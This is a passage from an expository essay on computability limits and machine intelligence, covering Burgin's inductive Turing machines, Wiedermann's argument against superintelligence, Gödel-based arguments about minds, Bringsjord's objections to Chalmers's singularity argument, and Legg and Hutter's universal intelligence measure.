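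3. Run D on its own code d. H's output on (d, d) must eventually stay at one answer. If it stays at "settles", D switches for ever and never settles. If it stays at "does not settle", D eventually leaves its output alone, so D settles. H is wrong in both cases.

Burgin proves in *Algorithmic Problem Complexity* that this question reduces to whether an ordinary program halts on every input. One such reduction takes an inductive machine M and an input x, and produces a program that, given a number n, simulates M on x and halts once M's output has changed n times. The program halts for every n exactly when M's output never stops changing. A first-order machine that could decide whether a program halts on every input could therefore do H's job, which is impossible because H does not exist.

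Burgin and Chaitin (2005), in *Algorithmic complexity and inductive decidability*, connect the same limit with program length. The complexity of a word is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No Turing machine can compute this for all words, but an inductive machine can, by printing the length of the shortest program found so far. However, no first-order inductive machine can compute the length of the shortest *inductive* program for all words, or determine in general whether a given inductive program is the shortest one for its output.

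### Higher orders

Burgin went beyond this limit by changing the memory. On an ordinary tape, the head can move from a cell only to its left or right neighbour. In a *structured memory*, cells can have many types of connection, and a rule can send the head along a connection of a given type, however far away the other end is. If an ordinary Turing machine can compute the connections, the inductive machine is of the first order, and it can solve no problem that a simple inductive machine could not. A second-order machine has connections that a first-order machine computes in the limit, a third-order machine has connections from a second-order machine, and so on.

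This helps because the connections between cells can record which programs halt on which inputs. Each cell's number codes a program and an input, and a connection of type h leads from that cell to a cell marked "yes" if the program halts on the input, and to a cell marked "no" otherwise. A first-order machine can determine where each connection should go. Once the memory is finished, a second-order machine can find out whether a given program halts on a given input by following one connection. To determine whether a program halts on *every* input, it prints "yes", looks up the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and changes the answer to "no" if it finds an input on which the program runs for ever. This is the same procedure as for the halting problem, except that the machine looks up results instead of simulating the program.

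| Order | Problems it can settle | Example that the order below cannot settle | Connections that the memory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δ2 | – | Those that a Turing machine can compute |
| 2 | Δ3 | The program halts on every input | Those that a first-order machine settles in the limit |
| 3 | Δ4 | The program halts on all but finitely many inputs | Those that a second-order machine settles in the limit |

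Every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy can be solved by an inductive Turing machine of some order. Burgin set out the correspondence between these orders and the hierarchy in *The arithmetical hierarchy and inductive Turing machines* (1988).

The definition of a second-order machine mentions only machines and their memories, leaving a major assumption unstated. A first-order machine working on the connections eventually gets each one right, but there are infinitely many, and they are never all right at once. The second-order machine starts with the entire finished network, which requires either completing an infinite process before the first step or supplying what is in effect an oracle. Running a first-order machine for longer never produces a second-order one. Burgin's argument that inductive machines are realistic therefore supports only the first order, which *From the Closed Classical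 Algorithmic Universe to an Open World* singles out as the closest to conventional algorithms.

### The dispute between Burgin and Davis

Researchers accept the theorems about first-order machines but disagree about what the theorems mean. Burgin claims that inductive machines are algorithms, that they describe modern computers better than Turing machines do, and that they refute the Church-Turing thesis.

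He considers the rule that an algorithm must stop to give a result a habit of thought. He mentions a set of axioms that can be used to prove the thesis, one of which requires both that a result arrive after finitely many steps and that we know when it has arrived. Without the second requirement, first-order inductive machines also count as algorithms. Gold and Putnam kept to the stricter usage and did not present their own limiting functions as algorithms.

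The logician Martin Davis (2006), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Consensus and Opposition*, replied that mathematicians had understood these matters for decades. He objected only to misleading claims about physical systems, not to the mathematics. In his view, a computational result is useful only if we can at least recognise it as the result we wanted, a requirement that Burgin removes.

As evidence from physical systems, Burgin points out that modern computers do not stop when they have done their work. Early computers printed a result and then stopped or moved on to another problem, whereas a screen shows results only while the computer is running. An operating system or a network that halts has failed. These observations are correct, but they don't favour inductive machines. An operating system's output keeps changing while people use it, so it has no result under Burgin's definition,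 and he notes that we want an operating system to run reliably rather than produce a final output. When a screen keeps displaying a sum, a Turing machine could have calculated that sum and then halted. None of his examples involves a computer giving an answer its user could rely on to a question that Turing machines can't answer.

He also points out that people are often content with a provisional result, such as the first few digits of a number that a program is still calculating. But those digits can usually be guaranteed, and an ordinary Turing machine can calculate as many guaranteed digits as we ask for and then halt. The provisional answer "does not halt" is different because it has no margin of error that shrinks as the machine runs.

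Whether inductive Turing machines refute the Church-Turing thesis depends on what the thesis covers. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, say that it originally concerned human computation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that some claims now bearing the name are only distantly related to what Church and Turing proposed. A clerk with pencil and paper could carry out every step of the inductive procedure but, if asked whether the Goldbach program halts, could only reply that it hasn't so far. If an effective method has to enable the clerk to give the answer, the procedure is not an effective method for the halting problem, so it is not a counterexample to the original thesis. Burgin is free to use "algorithm" more broadly, but that would give a counterexample only to a broader thesis.

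### Do ordinary machines leave their users equally uncertain?

Burgin answered the complaint that nobody can tell when an inductive machine has finished by arguing that ordinary Turing machines are no better, because we often can't tell whether one will ever produce a result. There is no general limit on how long we might have to wait. *Refining Mark Burgin's Case against the Church–Turing Thesis* (Daylight, 2024) reports his argument with approval.

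That is true of Turing machines in general, but not of a Turing machine that decides a problem. Such a machine halts on every instance, so we can compute how long it takes by running it and counting the steps. The uncertainty Burgin describes applies to machines that only confirm the "yes" cases.

| Machine | Instances on which the right answer ends up on the tape | When the user knows that the answer is final |
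|---|---|---|
| Turing machine that decides whether a number is prime | All | On every instance, when the machine halts |
| Universal machine that confirms halting | Those where the program halts | On those instances, when the simulation stops |
| Inductive machine that settles halting | All | Only where the program halts, when the simulation stops |

The last column is the same for the two machines that deal with halting. Burgin is right that users of both machines are equally ignorant while they wait. But computability theorists do not say that the universal machine solves the halting problem, because a user may wait forever without an answer, so the comparison gives no reason to say that the inductive machine solves it. Davis has the stronger argument, at least if solving a problem means supplying an answer that somebody can use as the answer.

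The same difficulty applies to a claim about speed. *Early Hypercomputers* reports, partly from correspondence with Burgin in 2005, that inductive machines can be more efficient than ordinary ones as well as more powerful. For example, an inductive machine could test a number by printing "prime" and then searching for a divisor. If the number is prime, the machine has its final answer at the first step. It seems faster than any ordinary test only because the measure leaves out the steps needed to confirm the answer.

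Burgin's ranking of machines by the problems they solve therefore depends on what counts as solving. A laptop whose memory we can always extend can run the halting procedure today. If settling a problem counts as solving it, the laptop ranks above Turing intelligence, and by the reconstruction in the previous section it is superintelligent relative to the class of all Turing machines. If only deciding counts, the same laptop with the same program has just Turing intelligence. It behaves identically in both cases, so ranking higher in this way cannot be what people have in mind when they ask whether a machine could be superintelligent.

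### Output that the machine can extend but never erase

Daylight tried to strengthen Burgin's case with a more modest machine. A *Refined Burgin Machine* has the same kind of program as a Turing machine, and an observer can read its output tape while it runs. The machine can add symbols to the output but can never change or erase them. Its result is the word on the output tape once it has stopped adding symbols, even if it never halts.

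Whether such a machine can solve the halting problem depends on how we write the answers. If "does not halt" is 0 and "halts" is 01, the machine prints 0, simulates the program, and adds a 1 if the simulation stops. If we swap the two codes, no Refined Burgin Machine can solve the problem, because adding a 1, which can't be erased, would confirm that the program runs forever, and that is impossible. Codes such as 0 and 1, where neither is the beginning of the other, don't work either. The first symbol would commit the machine to an answer, and an ordinary Turing machine could copy that answer and halt.

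Daylight proves that these machines compute more functions than Turing machines. The proof uses a machine V that takes a Turing machine M and an input w. V prints 0 and simulates M on w. If M halts with output 0, V adds a 1; otherwise, the 0 stays unchanged. V's result therefore always differs from M's. If a Turing machine T computed the same function as V, there would also be a Turing machine E that takes a code e and gives T's result on the pair (e, e). Given its own code, E would have to produce a result that differs from its own result, so T cannot exist.

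Simple inductive machines can do everything that Refined Burgin Machines can, and they can also settle the halting problem when the codes are the wrong way round. For functions from numbers to written words, Refined Burgin Machines therefore lie strictly between Turing machines and simple inductive machines. For yes-or-no problems, their advantage over Turing machines disappears if we require codes where neither answer is the beginning of the other. A similar machine by the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Arto Mutanen shows why this matters. It records its results as complete equations, such as f(3) = 8, and may erase them later. If we forbid erasing, its power drops to that of a Turing machine, since nothing it adds can alter an equation it has already written.

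Daylight concludes that the Church-Turing thesis is false even for isolated computers that work through one job at a time, because they print their output piece by piece and people act on the first pieces before the last ones appear. For example, someone waiting for the shortest route through a network would like to see its first stretch early. But Turing machines can find shortest routes, so this example shows only that early output is convenient.

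His example of a program checker is more relevant. The checker prints 0, runs a piece of software, and adds a 1 if the software ever uses a certain other program. Suppose the software is meant to run indefinitely and never uses that program. The tape stays at 0, and engineers may stop the checker after a while and rightly conclude that the 0 is final, but only because they understand the software. An observer who saw only the tape would know no more than the observer of the Goldbach program.

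Davis also doubted that any device could be shown to exceed Turing machines. According to a later paper's summary of his *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. A device might give a million correct answers about halting, but a Turing machine with those answers stored in a table would give the same million. Daylight borrows a reply from Peter Kugel, an early advocate of limit computation as a model of thought. Finite data can't show that a laptop is a Turing machine either, since a finite automaton could produce the same data, yet people still find the Turing machine a useful model.

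Kugel's reply is a fair defence of using infinite models, but it doesn't put the two models on an equal footing. Given more time and memory, a primality test on a laptop gives more answers that we know to be right. The inductive halting procedure also improves, because it corrects more of its early mistakes, but we can't tell its remaining wrong "does not halt" answers from the right ones.

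## Where human minds stand in the hierarchy, and whether machines can pass them

Burgin graded machines by the problems they can solve, but did not work out where people belong on the scale. Jiří Wiedermann attempted this in *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012). He concluded that machines may come to solve problems much faster and more reliably than people do, but will never be superintelligent *in kind*, because they will never solve a problem that people could not solve even in principle.

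His argument has seven steps:

1. Thinking is a form of computation, in organisms and in machines.
2. A thinking system of fixed size can do no more than a finite automaton that exchanges symbols with its surroundings.
3. A system that also grows and changes, with no limit on time, is equivalent to a Turing machine with *advice*, meaning outside information that may be impossible to compute.
4. Machines with advice can solve problems that Turing machines can't, and more advice lets them solve more.
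5. Human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ2 in the arithmetical hierarchy.
6. Nobody knows a systematic way to obtain uncomputable advice, and faster hardware cannot make up for the lack of it.
7. People and machines therefore face the same limits.

The results about the power of advice are theorems, but Wiedermann presents the claims about what thinking systems are equivalent to, and about Σ2, as theses. Nobody can prove these theses because "thinking system" has no formal definition.

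### Evolving automata and machines with advice

Wiedermann uses physics to argue that a brain is finite. He cites an estimate that a kilogram of matter in a litre of space can hold at most about 10³¹ bits. An automaton with that much memory has an enormous but fixed number of states.

A system can exceed any fixed number of states only if its construction changes. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, model this with an infinite sequence of finite automata, only one of which is active at a time. When the active automaton enters a state it shares with the next one, it stops and the next one continues from that state, which carries information forward. Such an *evolving automaton* is finite at every moment, but there need not be any program that calculates the thousandth automaton from the ones before it. The sequence can therefore contain information that no Turing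 machine could produce.

An *interactive Turing machine with advice* gets the same power in a different way. It reads an endless stream of symbols through one port and writes another through a second. Once it has read t symbols, it can retrieve the advice for any number up to t, a finite string that appears on a special tape. This string depends only on the number, whereas an oracle's answer depends on the question.

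The two models are equivalent. A machine with advice can imitate an evolving automaton if the advice describes each new automaton when its turn comes. An evolving automaton can also imitate a machine with advice, because each automaton in the sequence can have enough states to store the machine's memory and all the advice it has received so far.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen show in *Non-Classical Turing Machines* how advice solves the halting problem. For program-input pairs with a combined length of n symbols, the advice is a pair that eventually halts and runs at least as long as any other halting pair of that length. To decide whether a given pair halts, the machine runs it alongside the advice pair, one step of each at a time. If the given pair halts no later than the advice pair, the machine answers "halts". If the advice pair halts first, the given pair will run forever, because no halting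 pair of that length runs longer than the advice pair.

For example, suppose that only four pairs of length n halt, after 3, 8, 20 and 112 steps. The advice is the pair that takes 112 steps, and any pair of length n still running after 112 steps never halts. One string of n symbols is therefore enough to answer every halting question of length n.

A counting argument shows why more advice solves more problems. Suppose the questions are strings of 0s and 1s, and a machine can consult only the advice for the length of its question. With k bits of advice, a given machine can produce at most 2ᵏ patterns of answers to the questions of length n. With k + 1 bits, a machine that looks up the answers to the first k + 1 questions can produce 2ᵏ⁺¹ patterns, including at least one that the given machine cannot produce with k bits. If we go through the machines, one per question length, and choose a pattern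 that each cannot produce, we get a problem that can be solved with k + 1 bits but that no machine can solve with k.

Advice of n bits, n² bits, n³ bits and so on therefore gives a series of levels with no highest member. Wiedermann infers that the power of thinking systems has no theoretical upper limit, but there is a limit for yes-or-no problems. There are 2ⁿ questions of length n, so 2ⁿ bits of advice can list all the answers. A machine with that much advice can solve every yes-or-no problem, at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy or outside it, by looking up the answer in a table.

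### Red-green machines and the Σ2 limit

For the human level, Wiedermann uses another model that he developed with van Leeuwen, the *red-green Turing machine*. It is an ordinary Turing machine except that it has no halting state and each of its states is either red or green. The machine *recognises* a problem if it eventually stays in green states on exactly the instances where the answer is "yes". It *accepts* the problem if it also eventually stays in red states on all the others.

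The colours serve the same purpose as the words on an inductive Turing machine's output tape. For the halting problem, we colour the program's halting state green and every other state red, and let the program loop in the green state once it halts. Accepting is the same as settling, so red-green machines accept exactly the problems in Δ2.

Recognition reaches further, because the machine may keep changing colour forever when the answer is "no". Suppose we want to know whether a program runs forever on at least one input. A red-green machine can try the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, staying green during each run and flashing red whenever a run halts. If some run never halts, the machine stays green from then on, and if they all halt, it flashes red infinitely often. This problem is in Σ2 but not in Δ2, and red-green machines recognise exactly the problems in Σ2.

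Wiedermann gives several reasons to think that people rank no higher than this level. Different models of open-ended thinking lead to the same level. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that the human mind might be able to decide statements of the form "there is an x such that for all y". Mathematicians sometimes settle individual halting questions. Busy beaver values grow so fast that no computable increase in hardware speed could keep up.

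None of these results shows where human minds stand in the hierarchy. The models agree because they all formalise the same idea, a procedure that may revise its answer, and nobody has shown that human thought can do everything such a procedure can, or that it can do no more. Settling individual halting questions doesn't make a person more powerful than a Turing machine, which could store the same answers in a table. The growth of busy beaver values limits what speed can achieve for both people and machines.

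Even if Wiedermann's bound were correct, it would not support the conclusion. An upper limit on people does not prevent machines from passing them, and a low limit would make passing them easier. Every row of this table is consistent with the bound.

| Level of people | Level of the machine | Is the machine superintelligent in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Turing machine | yes |
| Turing machine | Turing machine | no |
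| Turing machine | Turing machine with the halting oracle | yes |
| Turing machine with the halting oracle | Turing machine | no |

To rule out the rows with a "yes", Wiedermann would need a *lower* limit on people and an upper limit on machines.

### Advice that exists but that nobody can get

The upper limit on machines has to rest on the claim that nobody can obtain the advice. Wiedermann concedes this. His proof shows that the right string exists for each n but gives no way to find it, so nobody can deliberately use the extra power to solve a chosen problem. In 2001, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen had already asked whether their machines could solve any concrete undecidable problem, and answered "no".

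This concession allows a much shorter argument for his conclusion, one that doesn't use the hierarchies of advice or the Σ2 bound. If thinking is computation, and neither people nor machines can get uncomputable information, neither can do more than a Turing machine. A person with unlimited paper and time can follow any program, so people have Turing intelligence too.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen nevertheless maintain that real systems already exceed Turing machines. Their main example is the Internet, whose sites and software change in ways no program can predict. In their simulation, the advice supplies the future actions of users and the delays of messages. But each change is a finite piece of data that an ordinary interactive machine could read as input when it happened. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen agree that interaction alone adds no uncomputable power. The Internet therefore exceeds a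 Turing machine only if we count its users' decisions as part of the machine instead of as input.

Unpredictable changes also need not be useful. With probability 1, no Turing machine can print a given endless record of coin tosses, yet tossing coins does not help anyone decide the halting problem. The computability theorist John Case notes in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that even in a discrete universe with random events, the expected behaviour is computable if the probabilities are.

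The same difficulty affects a later application of the theory. In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue that a fixed language model is equivalent to a finite automaton with output, within the length of text it can process. They also argue that an endless *lineage* of ever more capable models is equivalent to a Turing machine with advice, and so is more powerful than an ordinary Turing machine. This holds for all mathematically possible lineages, including those in which the thousandth model happens to contain the right halting advice, but it doesn't give engineers a way to build that model.

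### Which people, and how much time?

The comparison also depends on what we allow people to use. Wiedermann counts a person and their equipment as a single thinking system, and gives the example of an astronomer with the Hubble telescope. On this definition, no machine could outrank people, because a person could use that machine.

The result is the opposite for a brain without equipment. By Wiedermann's own account, such a brain is a finite automaton with some fixed number of states, N. Suppose it hears a long series of clicks, one at a time, and must say whether their number is a multiple of N + 1. This requires a different state for each possible remainder, or N + 1 states in total. The brain has one too few, but a slightly larger automaton that only counts clicks could solve the problem, and would therefore be superintelligent in kind.

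A person with pencil and paper can write the count down, which removes the difference. So if people have unlimited paper but no other equipment, Wiedermann's conclusion is correct, and not merely by definition.

People also need unlimited time. A long human life lasts about two and a half billion seconds, so nobody could finish a calculation of a trillion steps at one step a second. In this theory people can still do it "in principle", and finishing it in a minute does not make a computer superior in kind. Good and Bostrom require only that a machine far surpass people in what it does, so a machine could meet their definitions within the limits Wiedermann describes.

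### Gödel's theorem and the claim that people exceed Turing machines

Some philosophers and scientists reject the assumption that thinking is computation. Their best-known argument starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931. Let F be a system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. F is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first theorem is that if F is consistent, there is a true statement of arithmetic that F cannot prove. His second is that if F is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetic statement that expresses its own consistency.

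The halting problem provides a convenient example of the first theorem. Let D be a program that searches through all the proofs in F, and halts if it finds a proof that D never halts. (A program can get hold of its own code, so this definition is not circular.)

- Suppose F proves that D never halts. D will find this proof and halt. F can then also prove that D halts, by going through the run step by step, so F is inconsistent.
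- If F is consistent, it therefore has no proof that D never halts. The search fails, and D runs forever. "D never halts" is true, but F cannot prove it.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows the mind is not a machine. If a mathematician's mind were a machine, it could prove only the arithmetic statements that some system F can prove. But the mathematician can follow the reasoning above and see that the program D for that system never halts, which F cannot prove. The mind is therefore not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine. Penrose later applied the argument to the methods of mathematicians as a whole and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

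The standard reply is that the mathematician has proved less than Lucas supposes. The reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, D never halts, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To outdo F, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Here F is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, including its habits and errors, so its consistency is harder to judge than that of a short list of familiar axioms, which may seem obvious. As Case puts it, such arguments confuse being consistent with being *known* to be consistent. Even a short list can mislead an expert. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a handful of axioms, and in 1902 he learned from a letter by Bertrand Russell that they led to a contradiction.

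A person could therefore be a machine without being able to tell which one, or be a particular consistent machine without being able to prove it consistent. Penrose would answer that mathematicians can see that their accepted methods are sound. That may be true of each method separately, but it does not follow that anyone could recognise a description of all the methods together and see that it was sound.

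Case's second objection is that a simple procedure turns a description of F into the program D, and a machine can carry it out as well as a person can. He thinks many of these arguments amount to "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine". He also observes that nobody claims people can solve the halting problem. Even if Lucas were right, then, we would have no reason to put people at the level of the halting oracle.

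Wiedermann explains the success of mathematicians differently. He says they search through known results, adapt them and combine them, sometimes over generations, until somebody has all the pieces needed for a particular proof. This is a plausible description of how the five-state busy beaver value was found, but an ordinary Turing machine could work the same way, so the explanation does not support his claim that thinking systems have more than Turing power.

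Others have looked for the extra power in the brain's physical structure. In *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007) note that people who credit the mind with such power disagree about what it consists of. Their own candidate is a neural network whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Hava Siegelmann proved that such networks can do things that no Turing machine can, but the power comes from the digits, which work much like advice. For example, the nth digit of a single connection strength could be the answer to the nth halting question. If a Turing machine can compute the digits, the advantage disappears. Noise limits the precision of any physical connection, and nobody has explained how the right digits would get into a brain.

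### Bringsjord's objection to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with Good's argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can. He distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

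1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each premise applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers supposes that people will build AI by a method they can keep improving, as they improve a computer program, and that the improved method will yield a more intelligent system. To get from AI+ to AI++, he supposes that a more intelligent system is also better at designing intelligent systems, so the improvement repeats.

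Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, objects that machines cannot climb these steps if each one is an increase in computational power. If the first AI has Turing intelligence, it could itself run any program it writes for its successor, so the successor can solve no problem that its designer could not. The same applies to each later successor, so no machine in the chain rises above the first one's level.

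The reasoning is sound for machines that write programs for ordinary computers. But Chalmers defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent person, not by computational class. Nobody attributes the difference between an average person and a great mathematician to an ability to decide the halting problem. Chalmers's mouse, likewise, fails at algebra, which a Turing machine can do. If intelligence can vary this much below the Turing limit, the limit doesn't prevent a machine from designing one more intelligent than itself.

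The objection also assumes that designing a machine means writing a program. A designer with Turing intelligence could in principle build a physical device that does something no program can, if the laws of physics permit one. People could do the same, so this would not give machines an advantage.

Bringsjord also objects to the first premise. He believes that people already exceed Turing machines, in which case no computer program will ever match them. In 2006 he and several colleagues argued for this using busy beaver values. They reasoned that people have found the values for small numbers of states, and that anyone who can find the value for n states can eventually find it for n + 1. People could therefore find all the values, which no Turing machine can do. The step from n to n + 1 is doubtful, since the six-state value is still unknown and the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough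 to prove the 748-state value.

In a podcast by Mind Matters (2022), Bringsjord gave a less technical reason. He said that most of what we praise in human intelligence, especially creativity, corresponds to no known algorithm that is certain to work. That is true, but people have no such algorithm either. They use methods that often succeed and sometimes fail, and a computer can do the same. The draft *Will AI Succeed?*, written for a debate with Bringsjord, argues more generally that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and that no such argument is as widely accepted as the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

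This reply leaves open whether machines will match people. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that those who expect machines to surpass people have neither a proof nor empirical evidence, and so believe it on faith. Computability theory cannot settle that dispute, because the dispute is about what engineers will build below the Turing limit.

### What a relativistic computer would need

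Wiedermann mentions one possible way past the Turing limit using general relativity. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run for an infinite time while an observer on a different path waits for only a finite time. Any signal the computer sends can reach the observer within that finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by the end of the wait, the observer knows that the program never halts. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen show that a Turing machine that can use this method decides exactly the problems in Δ2, the same problems that a Turing machine with a halting oracle can decide.

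The best candidate is a rotating black hole. The computer orbits it while the observer falls in, and infinite time passes for the computer before the observer reaches the inner horizon, a boundary inside the black hole. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the fall is fatal. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi calculate that an observer falling into a slowly rotating black hole can cross the inner horizon without hitting the singularity on some paths, and argue that the observer could survive.

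Their calculation concerns what general relativity allows in an idealised case. A working device would also need:

- a black hole that lasts forever, although physicists expect black holes to evaporate
- a computer that never breaks down or runs out of energy
- unlimited memory, because a computer with fixed memory that never halts must eventually repeat itself, and an ordinary computer could detect that
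- an observer who can withstand and read the signals, which arrive with more and more energy near the inner horizon
- an inner horizon that is stable enough to reach, which many physicists doubt.

The observer would also have to pass the black hole's outer horizon before the wait was over. Nothing sent from inside that horizon can get out, so the observer could not tell anyone outside that a program never halts.

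## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Burgin and Wiedermann rank systems by the problems they could solve in principle, so a computer that beats chess champions ranks no higher than one that nobody has programmed yet. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead measure how well a system does at tasks it knows nothing about when it starts. They give each system a single number, its *universal intelligence*.

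### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote about adapting to circumstances, W. V. Bingham about solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg about achieving whatever a person wants to attain. These definitions all involve someone who has goals and interacts with surroundings they do not fully know beforehand. Legg and Hutter's own informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a person, a dog or a program.

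Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale of intelligence. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and a similar score for machines would shift whenever better machines were built.

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. This goal can cover many kinds of task, because the reward replaces instructions and an environment can give it for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

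In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two coins in each cycle and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, 2 is the best guess. The agent has to estimate the coins' bias from the tosses it has seen.

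Formally, an agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that does the same for each possible observation and reward. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would score as highly as a clever program with the same behaviour, because the measure depends only on what the agent does.

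### How much reward an agent can expect

Suppose a cautious agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. A more curious agent explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the cautious agent has about 90 and the curious one 36. Their totals are equal at 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the curious agent leads by 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count.

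A common solution is to multiply a reward i cycles in the future by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter decided against this, because any fixed γ limits how far ahead it pays to plan. With γ = 0.95 the limit is about 20 cycles, and some tasks need more. They instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The *value* of agent π in environment μ is then its expected total reward,

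V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1,

where rᵢ is the reward in cycle i and E[…] is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, weighted by their probabilities.

Under this rule, each environment determines how quickly its own rewards shrink. One of their examples has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if the agent's latest action differs from the one before. An agent that always alternates receives every possible reward. Each possible reward is half the previous one, so V depends on how fast an agent learns. An agent that misses the first ten rewards has lost more than 99.9% of the total.

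It can also depend on planning. In another example, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide, where it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and earns sixteen times what it would have earned by resting in that cycle. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for both cycles, but an agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

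### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

For Legg and Hutter, "a wide range of environments" means every environment that stays within the reward limit and whose probabilities a Turing machine can calculate. A series of coin tosses qualifies, because the probabilities are easy to calculate even though no program can predict the tosses. No computer could run an uncomputable environment to test an agent, and most such environments have no structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter also see no evidence that the physical universe is uncomputable in this sense.

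There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

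*Kolmogorov complexity* makes "simpler" exact. The complexity K(x) of a string x of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal Turing machine U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

U is called the *reference machine*, and both K and the final score depend on which one we choose. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short.

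Legg and Hutter apply K to environments by putting them all in a numbered list. K(μ) is the complexity of μ's number on the list, written in binary. A complex environment need not be difficult. An elaborate world has high complexity even if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The reference machine has to detect where a program ends, so no program can be the beginning of another. The weights of all the environments therefore add up to at most 1.

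The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. The score Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) lies between 0 and 1, but no agent can reach either end. As Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, one computable environment always pays the full reward and another never pays anything.

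*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with Legg and Hutter in relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
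|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.525 | 0.500 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B's is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.500. A scores higher because it does well in the simplest environment, although B is much better in the other two and has the higher unweighted average (0.67 against 0.43).

This is a toy example. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and even a simple game is likely to need a program far longer than three bits. The environments left out of the example could also reverse the result. The three weights add up to 7/8, which leaves up to 1/8 for all the others. If the others had all of that weight, and B earned over 0.2 more than A in them on average, B would have the higher score.

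Because K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing an agent in a large sample of simulated environments, with a computable complexity measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

Legg and Hutter don't calculate any scores, but they argue that the formula ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks low, because chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in other environments. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation ranks higher, because it can exploit some of the structure in many environments. A program that records the last two cycles of interaction ranks higher still, because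 it can also learn to alternate between up and down.

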